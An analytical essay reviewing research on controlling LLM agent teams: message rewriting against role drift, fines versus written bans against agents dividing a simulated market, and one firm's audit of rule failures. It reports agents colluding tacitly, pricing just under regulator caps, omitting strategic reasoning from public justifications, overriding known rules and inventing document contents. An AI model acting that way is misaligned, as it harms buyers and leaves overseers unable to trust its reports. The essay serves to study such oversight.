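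A tool restriction could have handled the executor more simply by denying it write access to the memory. But tool restrictions could not have stopped the memory-writer from giving advice, because advice is only text. A check on messages covers this gap in the other controls, and it might also catch the reviewer that puts a corrected function in its comments.

Rewriting a message to fit the sender's role does not carry out that role's task. In another example, a verifier had started to plan, and its rewritten message promises to check the retrieved evidence, but the verifier has not yet checked anything. The promise may still steer the agent back to its role, because the agent will later read it as its own earlier statement. Rewriting can also change a message's factual claims. For example, the original might say that option B is cheaper than one alternative, while the rewrite says that B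 is the cheapest of all.

ATC's published procedure never blocks a message, although the paper presents it as enforcing the contract before a message enters the conversation. The full version rewrites every message and releases the rewrite, regardless of how either the original or the rewrite scores. The harness guarantees that a rewrite takes place, but whether it fits the role depends on a language model. Maliha and colleagues prove that, by the measure above, their target vector is at least as good as a plain projection onto the role's space, but they acknowledge that the proof does not cover the text the model then writes.

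The model that rewrites the message may be the same one that wrote it, in which case it has the same trained defaults when correcting the message, as Seymour Cash did when supervising Claudius. A developer could turn ATC into a gate by withholding any message whose second score is still too high. Someone would then have to decide what happens to a run when an agent cannot produce an acceptable message.

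### Prompt, role field, workflow and rewriting compared

Maliha and colleagues tested ATC on three benchmarks with teams of ten or twelve agents. The hardest case was a team of twelve, built from at least five families of models, on EntCollabBench, the simulated company that Yu and colleagues designed. The main comparison there was:

| Method | What it adds | Tasks completed | Messages judged in role |
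|---|---|---:|---:|
| Role prompt | Nothing beyond each agent's instructions | 59.2% | 67.4% |
| Role field | An explicit role in every message | 62.9% | 72.6% |
| Fixed workflow | A set order of speakers | 66.8% | 78.2% |
| ATC | Scoring and rewriting of every message | 76.4% | 93.5% |

The role field helped less here than it did against echoing, perhaps because the agents did not fill it in themselves. Maliha and colleagues say that every message had a role field, but not who filled it in.

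The fixed workflow was the strongest alternative to ATC in all three team settings. It controls the order of turns, but a verifier can still use its turn to plan. The remaining gap of 9.6 points in completed tasks between the fixed workflow and ATC is Maliha and colleagues' main evidence that the content of turns needs checking as well as their order.

ATC's lead grew in three stress tests designed to confuse the agents. In the first, an agent was asked to do another agent's job. In the second, a correct result was sent through an agent with no authority to act on it. In the third, an earlier decision was revised late in the run. Success fell to between 39.8% and 44.1% with role prompts alone, compared with 55.2% to 58.6% for the fixed workflow and 68.4% to 72.1% for ATC.

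The advantage over the fixed workflow was smaller, at 6.5 points, in a team of ten agents that all ran on one model. With role prompts alone, the mixed team of twelve completed slightly fewer tasks than this uniform team (59.2% against 61.3%). With ATC, it completed slightly more (76.4% against 74.6%). Maliha and colleagues conclude that ATC lets a team use the different strengths of its models without the confusion of mixing them, but differences of about two points are weak support for that conclusion.

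### Which parts of ATC matter

To see what each part contributes, Maliha and colleagues removed one at a time and ran the mixed team of twelve again:

| Version | Tasks completed | Messages judged in role |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full ATC | 76.4% | 93.5% |
| Without the role's own space | 68.2% | 80.1% |
| Without the penalty for entering other roles | 70.4% | 84.3% |
| Without the contract | 71.6% | 86.8% |
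| Without the speech-act check | 72.1% | 87.5% |
| Without rewriting | 69.7% | 82.9% |

Removing the role's own space hurt results the most, which suggests that the vectors contribute more than the explicit rules. It is less clear how they contribute, because a commercial model accessible only through text cannot directly follow a target made of several hundred numbers. For such models, the paper describes the rewriting only as revision under role constraints, which probably means a prompt containing the role and its contract. The vectors could still be used to select which messages need a rewrite, but full ATC rewrites them all.

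The last row is harder to explain. Rewriting is the only step in the published procedure that changes what other agents read, so without it the agents should receive the original messages and complete about 59.2%, as they did with role prompts alone. They completed 69.7%. Maliha and colleagues comment that this version detects drift without reliably correcting it, but detection alone should not add ten points. Either the version without rewriting still intervened in some other way, or something besides the rewriting produced more than half of ATC's gain.

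The strength of the penalty also matters. When Maliha and colleagues forbade any overlap with other roles, the team completed 69.8% of tasks, fewer than with no penalty (71.3%). They also audited 100 messages in which an agent's duties properly overlapped with another's. At the chosen λ, ATC harmed 5.6% of these messages and preserved 94.3% of the relevant content. At four times that λ, it harmed 18.4%.

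If a run contains ten such messages and each faces the same independent risk, the chance that ATC spoils at least one is

1 − 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 0.44

A spoiled message doesn't always ruin the task, and the benefits evidently outweighed the harm on this benchmark. The opposite could be true in a system whose roles overlap more.

### What the check costs

Maliha and colleagues report that ATC adds little overhead. On EntCollabBench, a run took 32.4 seconds with ATC, 28.5 with the fixed workflow and 24.3 with role prompts alone. Compared with role prompts alone, ATC raised the number of tokens (pieces of words) generated per run from 116,000 to 132,800 and the number of model calls from 12.4 to 15.2.

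These numbers do not fit the method. If a model rewrites every message, the number of calls should roughly double unless the runs become much shorter. The paper also limits each turn to 512 tokens of output, so 12.4 calls could produce only about 6,300 tokens, far short of 116,000. The token counts may include the text that the models read, and the call counts may leave out the rewriting. Until someone explains the numbers, a developer would do better to plan for one extra model call per message.

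If the count of 12.4 calls is right, it also weakens the paper's account of why agents drift. Maliha and colleagues attribute drift to long conversations, in which the shared context outgrows the role prompt, but twelve agents that make 12.4 calls in total speak only about once each.

A cheaper version rewrites a message only if its first score exceeds a threshold:

| Threshold | Messages rewritten | Tasks completed | Messages judged in role |
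|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 24.7% | 71.3% | 85.1% |
| 0.35 | 46.8% | 73.9% | 89.2% |
| 0.20 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| None | 100% | 76.4% | 93.5% |

Rewriting the worst quarter of messages achieved about 70% of the improvement over role prompts alone. This looks like the better choice for most developers because it also leaves most of the agents' legitimate messages unchanged. A smaller encoder also saves time. The smallest one in the study cut encoding time by about two thirds, and the team still completed 73.6% of tasks.

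The developer also has to prepare the contract, which means writing a description of each role, collecting examples of proper behaviour, choosing the allowed speech acts and listing what the role requires and forbids. Maliha and colleagues recommend that researchers report how long this takes, but give no figure themselves. A team with stable roles does this work once, but a team that reorganises often would have to keep updating the contract. If the contract no longer matched the real division of labour, it would push agents back into jobs they no longer have.

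### How far the results can be trusted

The drop in role-drift energy, from 0.41 with role prompts alone to 0.11 with ATC, is the weakest evidence for the method. ATC computes the target from the same vectors that the score uses and gives the rewriting model the same contract, so a lower score mainly shows that the rewriting worked as designed. The 0.11 is also far below the average of 0.36 for stable messages in the pilot. Perhaps the rewriting adds the stock phrases of its role to every message, making it look more typical than a good message normally would.

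The score also disagrees with the other measure of drift. If the pilot averages held on the benchmark, an average of 0.41 would mean that

(0.41 − 0.36) ÷ (1.47 − 0.36) ≈ 5%

of messages had drifted with role prompts alone. The judge put the share at 32.6%. Maliha and colleagues caution that the pilot averages set no limits on the benchmark scores, which come from different messages. But the formula is the same, and a sixfold difference leaves it unclear what a given score means.

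Role consistency is scored by an automated judge with a fixed rubric, which Maliha and colleagues concede could introduce bias. Most judges will take a message that begins by announcing a check as a verifier's work, even if the check never happens. The judge's figure for ordinary agents also looks high beside MAST's 1.5%, but the first is a share of messages and the second a share of failures, so both could be right. If they are, most messages that stray from a role do little harm.

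Maliha and colleagues offer the pilot as evidence that drifting agents move towards other roles, and do not just wander off. Across the pilot messages, D_out and D_leak had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step. Some of that follows from the geometry. In the example with two roles, the two measures are always equal, so their correlation would be exactly 1 whatever the agents did. With more dimensions, and with role spaces at right angles to each other,

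D_out = D_leak + R

where R is the part of the message that belongs to no role. If D_leak and R vary independently and by the same amount, their correlation is already 1 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.71. Mixing stable and drifted messages in one sample, as the pilot seems to do, raises it further, since both measures are higher in the drifted group.

The averages are better evidence for the claim. D_out was 0.39 higher in drifted messages than in stable ones, and D_leak was 0.38 higher, so nearly everything that left the sender's role could have gone into another role. This evidence is weaker if the other roles' combined space captures almost any message about the task. It may do so in a team of twelve, where it combines 11 sets of 16 vectors and can have up to 176 dimensions. Scoring messages that perform none of the twelve jobs, such as small talk about the same customer, would test this.

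The result for completed tasks is the most persuasive because EntCollabBench checks them against business records. Maliha and colleagues averaged three runs with different random seeds but did not report any measure of spread. If they used all 200 of the benchmark's workflow tasks, the 9.6-point lead over the fixed workflow has a standard error of roughly 4.5 points from the choice of tasks alone, or somewhat less because both methods faced the same tasks. The lead is probably real, but differences of one or two points, such as those between neighbouring values of λ, could easily be noise.

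Maliha and colleagues also changed the benchmark, replacing its departmental specialists with general roles such as planner, verifier and memory-reader. They report a score of 55.1% for a single agent, although every task in the original requires agents from at least two departments. Their figures are therefore not comparable with those of Yu and colleagues, and it is unclear how much of the original access control remained.

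In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) take up an argument by Ao and colleagues (2026) that most comparisons of agent systems cannot show what caused an improvement. If one system gives its models more information or more chances to use it, any gain may come from that rather than from better coordination. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 prediction-market questions, with the same tools, prompt template and limit on each reply. No difference between any two arrangements remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

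The methods compared with ATC used the same role descriptions, tools and context limits, but none gave agents a second attempt at a message. The contract was also separate from the shared role descriptions, so agents using those methods may never have been given its list of required and forbidden acts. A fair comparison would put the contract in each agent's prompt and let the agent revise every message once before sending it. If the result came close to 76.4%, a developer could do without the encoder, the role spaces and the score.

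### When leaving the role gives a better answer

With ATC, agents kept to their roles and completed more tasks. But *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) found that in two simpler systems, models that left their roles gave more accurate answers. In one, a reader was supposed to answer questions from retrieved documents but could also draw on its memory. In the other, a decomposer was supposed to split a question into abstract sub-questions for a solver, but it sometimes put the answer in the sub-questions, so the solver only had to copy it.

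Each shortcut works only under certain conditions. When the researchers changed the evidence so it no longer matched the reader's memory, a reader without their role control answered 59% of questions correctly, compared with 87% for a reader with it. The lead agents that overruled a correct publication date made the same mistake of preferring memory to evidence. A decomposer that solves everything itself also loses the benefit of solvers working in parallel.

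The two studies may be compatible because they score success differently. In EntCollabBench, a task succeeds only if the right agent changes the right record, so an agent that does a colleague's job tends to make the task fail. In a question-answering test, a correct answer counts wherever it comes from. A check like ATC could therefore lower the score on such a test while working as intended, and its benefit would appear only once the documents changed.

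## A written ban and enforced sanctions in a simulated market

A check like ATC examines one message at a time, but some harm comes from a pattern that can't be seen in any single message. Two competing firms can keep prices high if each leaves one product to the other, yet each decision, such as making 60 units of product A this month, looks like ordinary business. In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published an experiment that tested a written ban and a system of fines on the same language models in the same market, to see whether either would stop the models from dividing up products this way.

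### How dividing a market pays

The market comes from Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. Two firms, each run by an agent, sell products A and B. In every round each agent decides how many units of each product to make, up to 100 in total. The agents cannot talk to each other and do not set prices. The price of each product depends on how much of it the two firms make together:

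price = 100 − total quantity ÷ 2

Economists call this a Cournot market, after the economist who described it in 1838. In the example below, firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, while firm 2 can make A for $50 and B for $40.

If each firm does the best it can against the other's quantities, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of its dearer one. This is the benchmark for competition. Both prices are then $63.33, and each firm earns

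23.33 × 46.67 + 13.33 × 26.67 ≈ $1,444

per round. Now suppose that firm 1 makes 60 units of A and no B, while firm 2 makes 60 units of B and no A. Both prices rise to $70, and each firm earns 30 × 60 = $1,800. Each gains $356 a round at the buyers' expense.

The arrangement requires each firm to pass up a short-term gain. Firm 1 could also make 20 units of B, which would earn it another $200 that round, push the price of B down to $60 and cost firm 2 $600. But if firm 2 retaliated and both went back to competing, firm 1 would lose $356 in every later round. A patient firm therefore stays out of the other's market, even without an agreement.

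Lin and colleagues found agents behaving much like this. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product and never returned to the market it had left. The buyers' surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, was 73% of the competitive level. In its notes, one agent planned to watch for "competitor re-entry in B or sudden retaliation". However, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered going back into a market it had left.

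In the Cournot market, the pressure to collude came from the prompt, which told each agent to maximise long-run profit. A ban on collusion therefore competes with another instruction in the same prompt. The pressure did not clearly come from a trained default, since Anthropic's shopkeeper also had a profit goal and its habits led it to give money away.

### How the experiment scored collusion

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far the firms had divided the market. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product. It is 0.5 when two firms sell equal amounts and 1 when one firm sells everything. Specialisation concerns a single firm, and for two products it comes to

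specialisation = (larger quantity − smaller quantity) ÷ total quantity

Competing firms also specialise a little when their costs differ, so the researchers compared each measure with its competitive value:

excess = (observed value − competitive value) ÷ competitive value

With the costs above, competition gives a concentration of 0.54 and a specialisation of 0.27. Complete division raises both to 1, for excesses of 0.86 and 2.67. The researchers then sorted each run into a tier:

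| Tier | Specialisation excess | Concentration excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | Zero or less | and zero or less |
| 1, mild | Any positive excess below tier 2 | or the same |
| 2, moderate | Above 0.25 | or above 0.15 |
| 3, strong | Above 0.75 | or above 0.50 |
| 4, severe | Above 1.50 | or above 0.80 |

A run could also reach tier 3 or 4 with somewhat lower values if both measures were high.

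The tiers don't take prices into account, and firms can divide a market without raising them. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the firms in Lin's experiments often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm specialises in a different product, the total for each product is 85 units and the price is $57.50, which is below the competitive price. Each firm earns about $1,438, slightly less than it would by competing. The specialisation excess is 2.2, so the run counts as severe collusion even though buyers are better off than they would be under competition.

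Profits in the new experiment suggest that this was common. Without governance, the two firms together earned an average of $79,829 per run. Two competing firms would earn $2,889 a round, so they would make the same amount in 27.6 rounds. The new runs lasted at least 25 rounds, and Lin's lasted 50. If the new runs lasted more than 27, the supposedly colluding firms earned less per round than competing firms would have. The figures show that the paper's reported "profit excess" of 26.6 compares the profit of a whole run with that of a single competitive round.

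The tiers are best read as a measure of market division, which may or may not involve collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion by how firms would react to each other, not by the outcome, because two high prices don't show whether either firm would punish a price cut. Market shares have the same limitation, since a firm might make mostly product A because A is cheap for it to make, without considering its rival.

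### A ban that changed little

The experiment used all six possible pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three pairings, both firms used the same model, and in the other three, they used different ones. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

In the ungoverned condition, the agents received no rules about competition. In the constitutional condition, every prompt included a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. It also warned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions. This "constitution" was only text in the prompt and had nothing to do with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method. In the institutional condition, software monitored the market and fined the firms. The mean tiers were:

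| Models | Ungoverned | Constitution | Institution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The constitution lowered the mean tier by only 0.08 and reduced severe runs from 45 to 40 out of 90. The difference in means has a standard error of about 0.16, so the constitution might have lowered the mean by as much as 0.4 tiers or raised it slightly. Either way, its effect was far smaller than the institution's.

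The ban seems to have helped Grok-4 Fast and made GPT-5 Mini worse. With 15 runs for each figure, changes of this size could be partly due to chance. If the change in GPT-5 Mini is real, it may be because the notice explained how market division works to agents looking for ways to make money.

The notice was also hard to follow. It prohibited specialising in some products and "ceding others to competitors", but it did not define how much specialisation was too much, and even a firm that is competing makes nearly twice as much of its cheaper product. It then told the agents to choose the quantities that would maximise their own firm's profit, the same goal that makes dividing the market attractive.

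A clearer ban might have worked better. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave a purchasing agent a regulation that required suppliers to have an environmental certificate for any purchase over $1,000. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much and delivered more slowly. When the prompt stated the certificate rule as a requirement and added no other pressure, ten of the twelve models complied every time. A supplier either has the certificate or doesn't, so the agent can recognise a violation within a single decision. In the Cournot market, a violation builds up over many rounds and depends partly on what the other firm does.

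### One breach from evidence to fine

The institution is built around a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warning, then fined, then suspended. Other moves lead back to active. Before the first round, the software publishes the graph as part of a file called the manifest, which also sets out the fines and the conditions for each move.

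Two programs apply it. The Oracle looks for evidence of a violation, and the Controller changes a firm's state and imposes the penalty. Neither has to ask a language model whether a violation occurred. A breach goes through them as follows:

1. Firm 2 makes almost nothing but product B for several rounds.
2. The Oracle calculates concentration and specialisation from the quantities that both firms can see. It also looks for firms changing their output together, or keeping it unusually similar for a long time. When a measure crosses its threshold, the Oracle opens a case that names the rule and the evidence.
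3. A set of instructions in the manifest matches the case to a move in the graph, here from active to warning.
4. The Controller checks that the graph permits this move from the firm's current state and that no waiting period applies. It then makes the move and records it in a log that it can add to but not alter.
5. In the next round, the prompts of both firms show that firm 2 is under review.
6. If the evidence persists, the Controller moves the firm to fined and deducts 35% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. The rate can rise to 75% and then to 100%.

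To earn a credit that lowers its fine by one level, a firm has to keep the market less divided for two rounds in a row. As a last resort, the Controller can suspend a firm, which sets its output to zero for a period such as five rounds.

The rules follow a format that the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom proposed in 1995. Each rule states who it covers, what act it requires, permits or forbids, what the act applies to, when the rule applies, and what happens if the rule is broken. Here, each firm must choose its quantities independently, or the Controller moves it from active to warning status. The constitution contained most of these elements, but its only mention of consequences was a vague reference to "regulatory scrutiny".

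A notice to firm 2 in round 25 of a GPT-5 Mini run shows what an agent sees. It listed the firm's status as "penalised" and its penalty rate as 100% of profits. The firm had paid $3,028.20, including $1,442 in round 11, and needed two clean rounds for relief. The notice advised it to diversify and listed the other firm's status as clear. Firm 2 had not been fined since round 11 but was still credited with no clean rounds, so the Controller evidently did not fine every lapse.

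Code imposes the fines, so no agent has to decide to punish another. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) adapts the governance graph to a simulated marketplace, alongside another design in which agents must give up some of their own gains to punish others. Each agent in that second design therefore has a reason to leave the punishment to others.

### What the institution achieved

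Under the institution, the mean tier fell from 3.10 to 1.82, and severe runs fell from 45 of 90 (50%) to 5 of 90 (5.6%). All six pairings improved. If the institution had no effect, all six would change in the same direction in about one of every 32 experiments. None of the 90 runs reached tier 0, so some market division remained.

The threat of fines did not stop most firms from committing a first offense. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, and its first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, an average of between four and five fines per run. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from firms that changed course after a warning or a fine.

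The institution did not rewrite or block the firms' decisions, so an agent could still make only product B and the market would accept its output. The exception was suspension, a structural control, but the Controller used it only 12 times and turned down 244 other requests because the evidence had not persisted long enough. The result is therefore evidence for sanctions, but provides little evidence about whether hard limits would work.

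The institution also changed what the agents read. Under the constitution, they read the same general text every round, while under the institution they read notices of their current status, what they had paid and how to recover. An agent has no money of its own, so it sees even a fine only as a lower profit in its records and a line in a notice. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of losing profit from that of reading "Diversify across commodities" at the right moment. Separating them would require running the market again with the same notices but no deductions, and once more with the deductions but only the constitution's text.

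The scoring also favours the institution, because the tiers are calculated from concentration and specialisation, and the Oracle opened cases against firms for high levels of both. A lower tier shows that the firms stopped doing what they were fined for, but not that buyers paid less. Total profits fell by 16%, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute to both weaker market division and the fines.

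### How large a fine has to be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for a penalty to deter a firm that cares only about profit:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that a violation leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from dividing the market. In the example with two firms, Δπ is $356 a round. If the Controller takes 35% of a $1,800 profit, the fine is $630, so it has to catch the firm in at least 56% of rounds. If the fine is the whole profit, catching the firm in 20% of rounds is enough.

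This may help to explain why fines did less in another experiment. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) added a "Warden" to a market in which two or three firms set prices. The Warden was the same language model as the firms, prompted to act as a regulator and impose fines. It generally had only a minor effect, and with some prompts the market did not improve at all. The fines were usually a few per cent of total profit, which may have been too small to matter. The weaker result could also be due to the Warden's reliance on a model's judgement, since the Oracle and Controller use fixed rules.

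Adding a weak penalty to a rule that already works can make some models less likely to follow it. In one version of the purchasing test, Okamoto and colleagues added to the regulation that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. The fine equals the price difference between the cheapest supplier and the cheapest certified one, so breaking the rule saves money on average unless detection is certain. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B's from 100% to 48%. Five other models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4.1 Fast, stayed at 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

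In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested a penalty that grows with the harm. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices over 300 rounds in a market that Fish and colleagues had used with GPT-4. With a prompt that stressed protecting profits, 76% of runs ended with prices above the competitive level. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left them too high. Deducting expected damages from the firms' profits brought prices close to the competitive level. The idea comes from an economic model by Harrington (2005), in which a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages based on the overcharge do. The institution's fines work somewhat like these damages because they are a share of profits.

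Garra's results also suggest that the prompt's wording can matter more than the constitution's failure implies. Without any regulation, average prices fell below the competitive level under a different prompt that encouraged the agents to explore and mentioned that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. In the original experiment with GPT-4, prices stayed above the competitive level under both prompts, so this benefit depends on the model.

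### When a limit becomes a target

A hard limit would seem to avoid the problem of choosing a penalty, since an agent cannot charge a blocked price and accept the penalty. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, ICML 2026) compared passive logging, a single request to revise the price, and a veto in a pricing market with two firms, and found that the effect of each depended on the model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while the request to revise pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 past it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three.

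The agents' notes suggest why. GPT-5.4 mini treated the regulator's cap as a fixed limit and set its price just under it. DeepSeek-Chat V3 aimed to exceed the cap, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about it as something it had discovered about the market. A veto can therefore block every price above the cap without making the market competitive, if the cap is too high and the agent raises its price to meet it. The developer has to know the right price before setting the cap, which is difficult in a real market where costs and demand change.

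The same could happen with the institution's thresholds. To regain good standing, a firm needs a concentration of 0.65 or less. At that level, one firm can still sell 77% of a product, compared with 64% under competition. If each firm did this with its cheaper product, the specialisation excess would be about 1.0, which the researchers classify as strong collusion. The Oracle also monitors specialisation, so it might still open a case. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds and propose testing for this.

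Reading the agents' explanations would not reliably expose such behaviour. Anto and Vazquez looked at private notes, public justifications and a fixed field in which the agent disclosed its strategy. The public justifications sometimes left out strategic reasoning that was in the notes, and the notes did not always reveal the strategy clearly. The fixed field was the most informative, but none of the three was reliable across models. This favours the Oracle's approach of judging firms by the quantities they produce, which they cannot misreport.

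### Combining norms with enforcement

A written rule and a penalty can also work together. In *Learning to Behave*, a short paper for the information-systems conference PACIS, Bojja and E (2026) put two Gemini 2.5 agents in a Stackelberg market, where one firm moves first and the other responds, and compared five forms of governance. Stating norms had so little effect that they call it "cheap talk". Combining norms with occasional, explained enforcement improved compliance, and the improvement carried over to a market the agents had not seen.

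Bojja and E describe these gains only as "directional improvements", so the evidence is weaker than in the Cournot experiment. There was also less to improve, because even without governance the agents engaged in predation (usually, accepting losses to drive out a rival) only about 13% of the time. Bojja and E attribute the low rate to the models' training as assistants.

They also found that behaviour settled early and then persisted, so the first few rounds would be the best time to enforce a rule. But many of the Cournot firms changed their behaviour after sanctions that began around the fifth round. The markets, models and penalties all differed, so it is unclear whether early enforcement matters in general, though a developer loses little by starting in the first round.

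### Changing the rules of the market

Sometimes a developer can remove the reason for bad behaviour without detecting or punishing it. In Garra's experiment, the most effective measure was adding a competitor that set its prices at random. This pushed the other firms' prices below the competitive benchmark for a market with such an entrant. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that having more competitors can also reduce collusion. Two patient language-model agents raised prices by 22% and three by 36%, but four raised them by only 11% and five by only 3%. Most experiments in this field use two firms, so they may overstate how much collusion there is to prevent in larger markets.

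Mixing different models is a less certain way to prevent collusion. In the *Fragility* experiments, language-model agents never reached stable collusion with agents that used Q-learning, an older method, to learn prices by trial and error. But in the Cournot market, pairs of different language models divided the products about as much as identical pairs did.

*House Rules* looks at a wider range of rules in a simulated economy where agents play poker, buy and sell code, and chat in public. With the same cooperative prompt throughout, removing public reviews of the code cut purchases over three hours from 12.2 to 2.5. When code became free for buyers but sellers were still paid, purchases rose to 32.0. More purchases are not necessarily better, since agents have little reason to refuse free code, but the change shows how much behaviour can shift under the same written instructions.

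Scoring had a strong effect too. When the poker tournament scored agents by their finishing places, some played safe to move up the rankings as others dropped out, a tactic called laddering that nobody had told them to use. The extreme form appeared in 19 of 291 cases, about 25 times as often as expected by chance. Showing each agent's model family led one agent to propose coordinating with others in its family, but none of them replied.

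## Rules that were in the prompt and broken anyway

Agents also break rules that are much plainer than the notice against collusion in the Cournot market, such as "check that a file exists before you cite it". Developers who find a breach often assume that the instructions left something out and add another rule. In 2026 a small firm checked that assumption against its own records.

### One firm's count of its failures

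Takase Studios is a two-person business that sells personalised Japanese calligraphy. About a dozen agent roles handle work such as site engineering, security and customer relations, and a human directs and reviews them. The agents remember nothing between sessions, so they start each session by reading the firm's rules, status files and reference documents. For months the firm responded to mistakes by writing more rules.

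The firm's report, *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), covers about 4,000 recorded conversations from February to July, all with Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8. Language models read the transcripts and looked for failures that a person or a program had caught. They found about 1,900 and sorted them into four classes:

- **Missing:** the agent's context did not contain the rule or fact it needed.
- **Without context:** the rule was there, but not the explanation of when it applies.
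- **Not recognised:** the rule and its explanation were both there, but the agent did not notice that they applied.
- **Overridden:** the agent recognised the rule and did something else, usually because a habit from training was stronger.

The firm began with conversations that contained the typical language of a correction. It then ran a census of all the others, to see whether the keywords had skewed the result. They had not:

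| Class | Keyword search (795 failures) | Census of the rest (1,118 failures) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missing | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Without context | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Not recognised | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| Overridden | 12.1% | 12.7% |

In the census, about 92% of failures happened while the agent had both the rule and its explanation. Many of these failures had little to do with roles. For example, an agent might cite a nonexistent file path or research a question the firm had settled a month earlier.

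The last two classes are hard to tell apart because a transcript records what an agent wrote and did, but often doesn't show whether it noticed a rule first. When a stronger model regraded a sample, it moved about 9% of the "not recognised" cases to "overridden" and could not decide another 13%. The firm's corrected estimate is about 72% not recognised and 19% overridden. A second, stricter sweep supported only the broad claim that more knowledge would not have fixed the great majority of failures, and raters agreed only moderately on that (a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The firm also found that the evidence quoted by its labelling models fully supported only 44% of their labels.

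Even with perfect labels, these shares would not tell a developer how often written rules fail. Suppose the agents face 10,000 occasions for a mistake, the rulebook covers 99% of them, and a rule cuts the chance of a mistake from 9% to 3%. Then

failures with a rule in the context = 9,900 × 0.03 = 297

failures without one = 100 × 0.09 = 9

and 97% of the failures happen with the rule in the context, as in the census. Yet without any rulebook there would have been 900 failures, so the rules would have prevented about two thirds of them. A firm with a thorough rulebook will find that most of its remaining failures break a rule it already has, whether its rules work well or badly. The census is a good reason to expect little from the next rule, but it says almost nothing about the value of the existing ones.

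The same problem affects the firm's claim that better models did not help. The share of failures in the "not recognised" class was 79.0%, 78.6% and 79.5% across three generations of model. If a new model had halved the failures in every class, that share would not have changed. Failures per conversation would be a more informative measure, but the firm's counts were too inconsistent to use this way. The same extraction prompt, run weeks apart, differed by 30% to 50% in the number of failures it detected.

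### Who caught the repeated work

The firm had several rules against redoing settled research, including one requiring agents to search its documents before they began. It found 19 cases in which the team had redone such work anyway, and recorded who or what had stopped each one. The human caught 14, gates caught five, and the written rules caught none.

After publication, the firm added a correction explaining that it had found the 19 cases by searching the human's messages for phrases used to correct an agent. When an agent reads the rule, searches the documents and finds the earlier work, the human has nothing to correct, so this method misses any duplicates the rule prevented. A gate, by contrast, logs each write it blocks. The firm has since recorded cases in which the written rules caught a mistake on their own, though these fall outside the period it studied.

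The zero therefore results from the method, so comparing it with the gates' five cannot show which works better. The method may also have inflated the human's 14, because a search of the human's messages can miss a duplicate that a gate blocked without anyone commenting on it.

The firm still held that checks belong in software, arguing that nobody can manage a mechanism they cannot audit. Written rules are easier to audit than the firm claimed. A working rule leaves no trace in ordinary records, but a developer can measure its effect by removing it and counting the mistakes.

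*It's Not a Missing Rule* describes a test in which the firm replayed moments where an agent had failed. It ran 192 replays using a small, a medium and a frontier model, each with and without the relevant rule. Two models from other families judged the results without knowing whether the rule had been included. Stronger models failed less often, and the rule helped the frontier model most, cutting its failure rate from 9% to 3%.

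If the firm divided the 192 runs evenly among the six combinations, each had 32 runs, and the two rates correspond to three failures and one failure. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the firm advises readers to trust only the direction of the difference.

Every replayed moment had ended in a failure the first time, yet the strongest model failed in fewer than one run in ten even without the rule. The original breaches may have been partly bad luck, since an unlikely mistake becomes likely when an agent makes hundreds of decisions. If so, a developer who rewrites a rule after every breach is often changing a rule that had nothing wrong with it. Or the replays may have lacked whatever caused the original mistake, such as a misleading note the agent had read an hour earlier. The firm does not report how much of each session it reproduced.

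### Two gates, one of them noisy

How well a gate works depends heavily on what the software has to recognise. The firm's agents used a web tool that could not read some PDF files and invented their contents from the title. A written warning about this failed three times. The firm then added a gate that blocked the tool from opening PDF addresses, and the problem ended. A program can easily recognise such an address, and the agents lost nothing of value because the tool's summaries of those files were invented.

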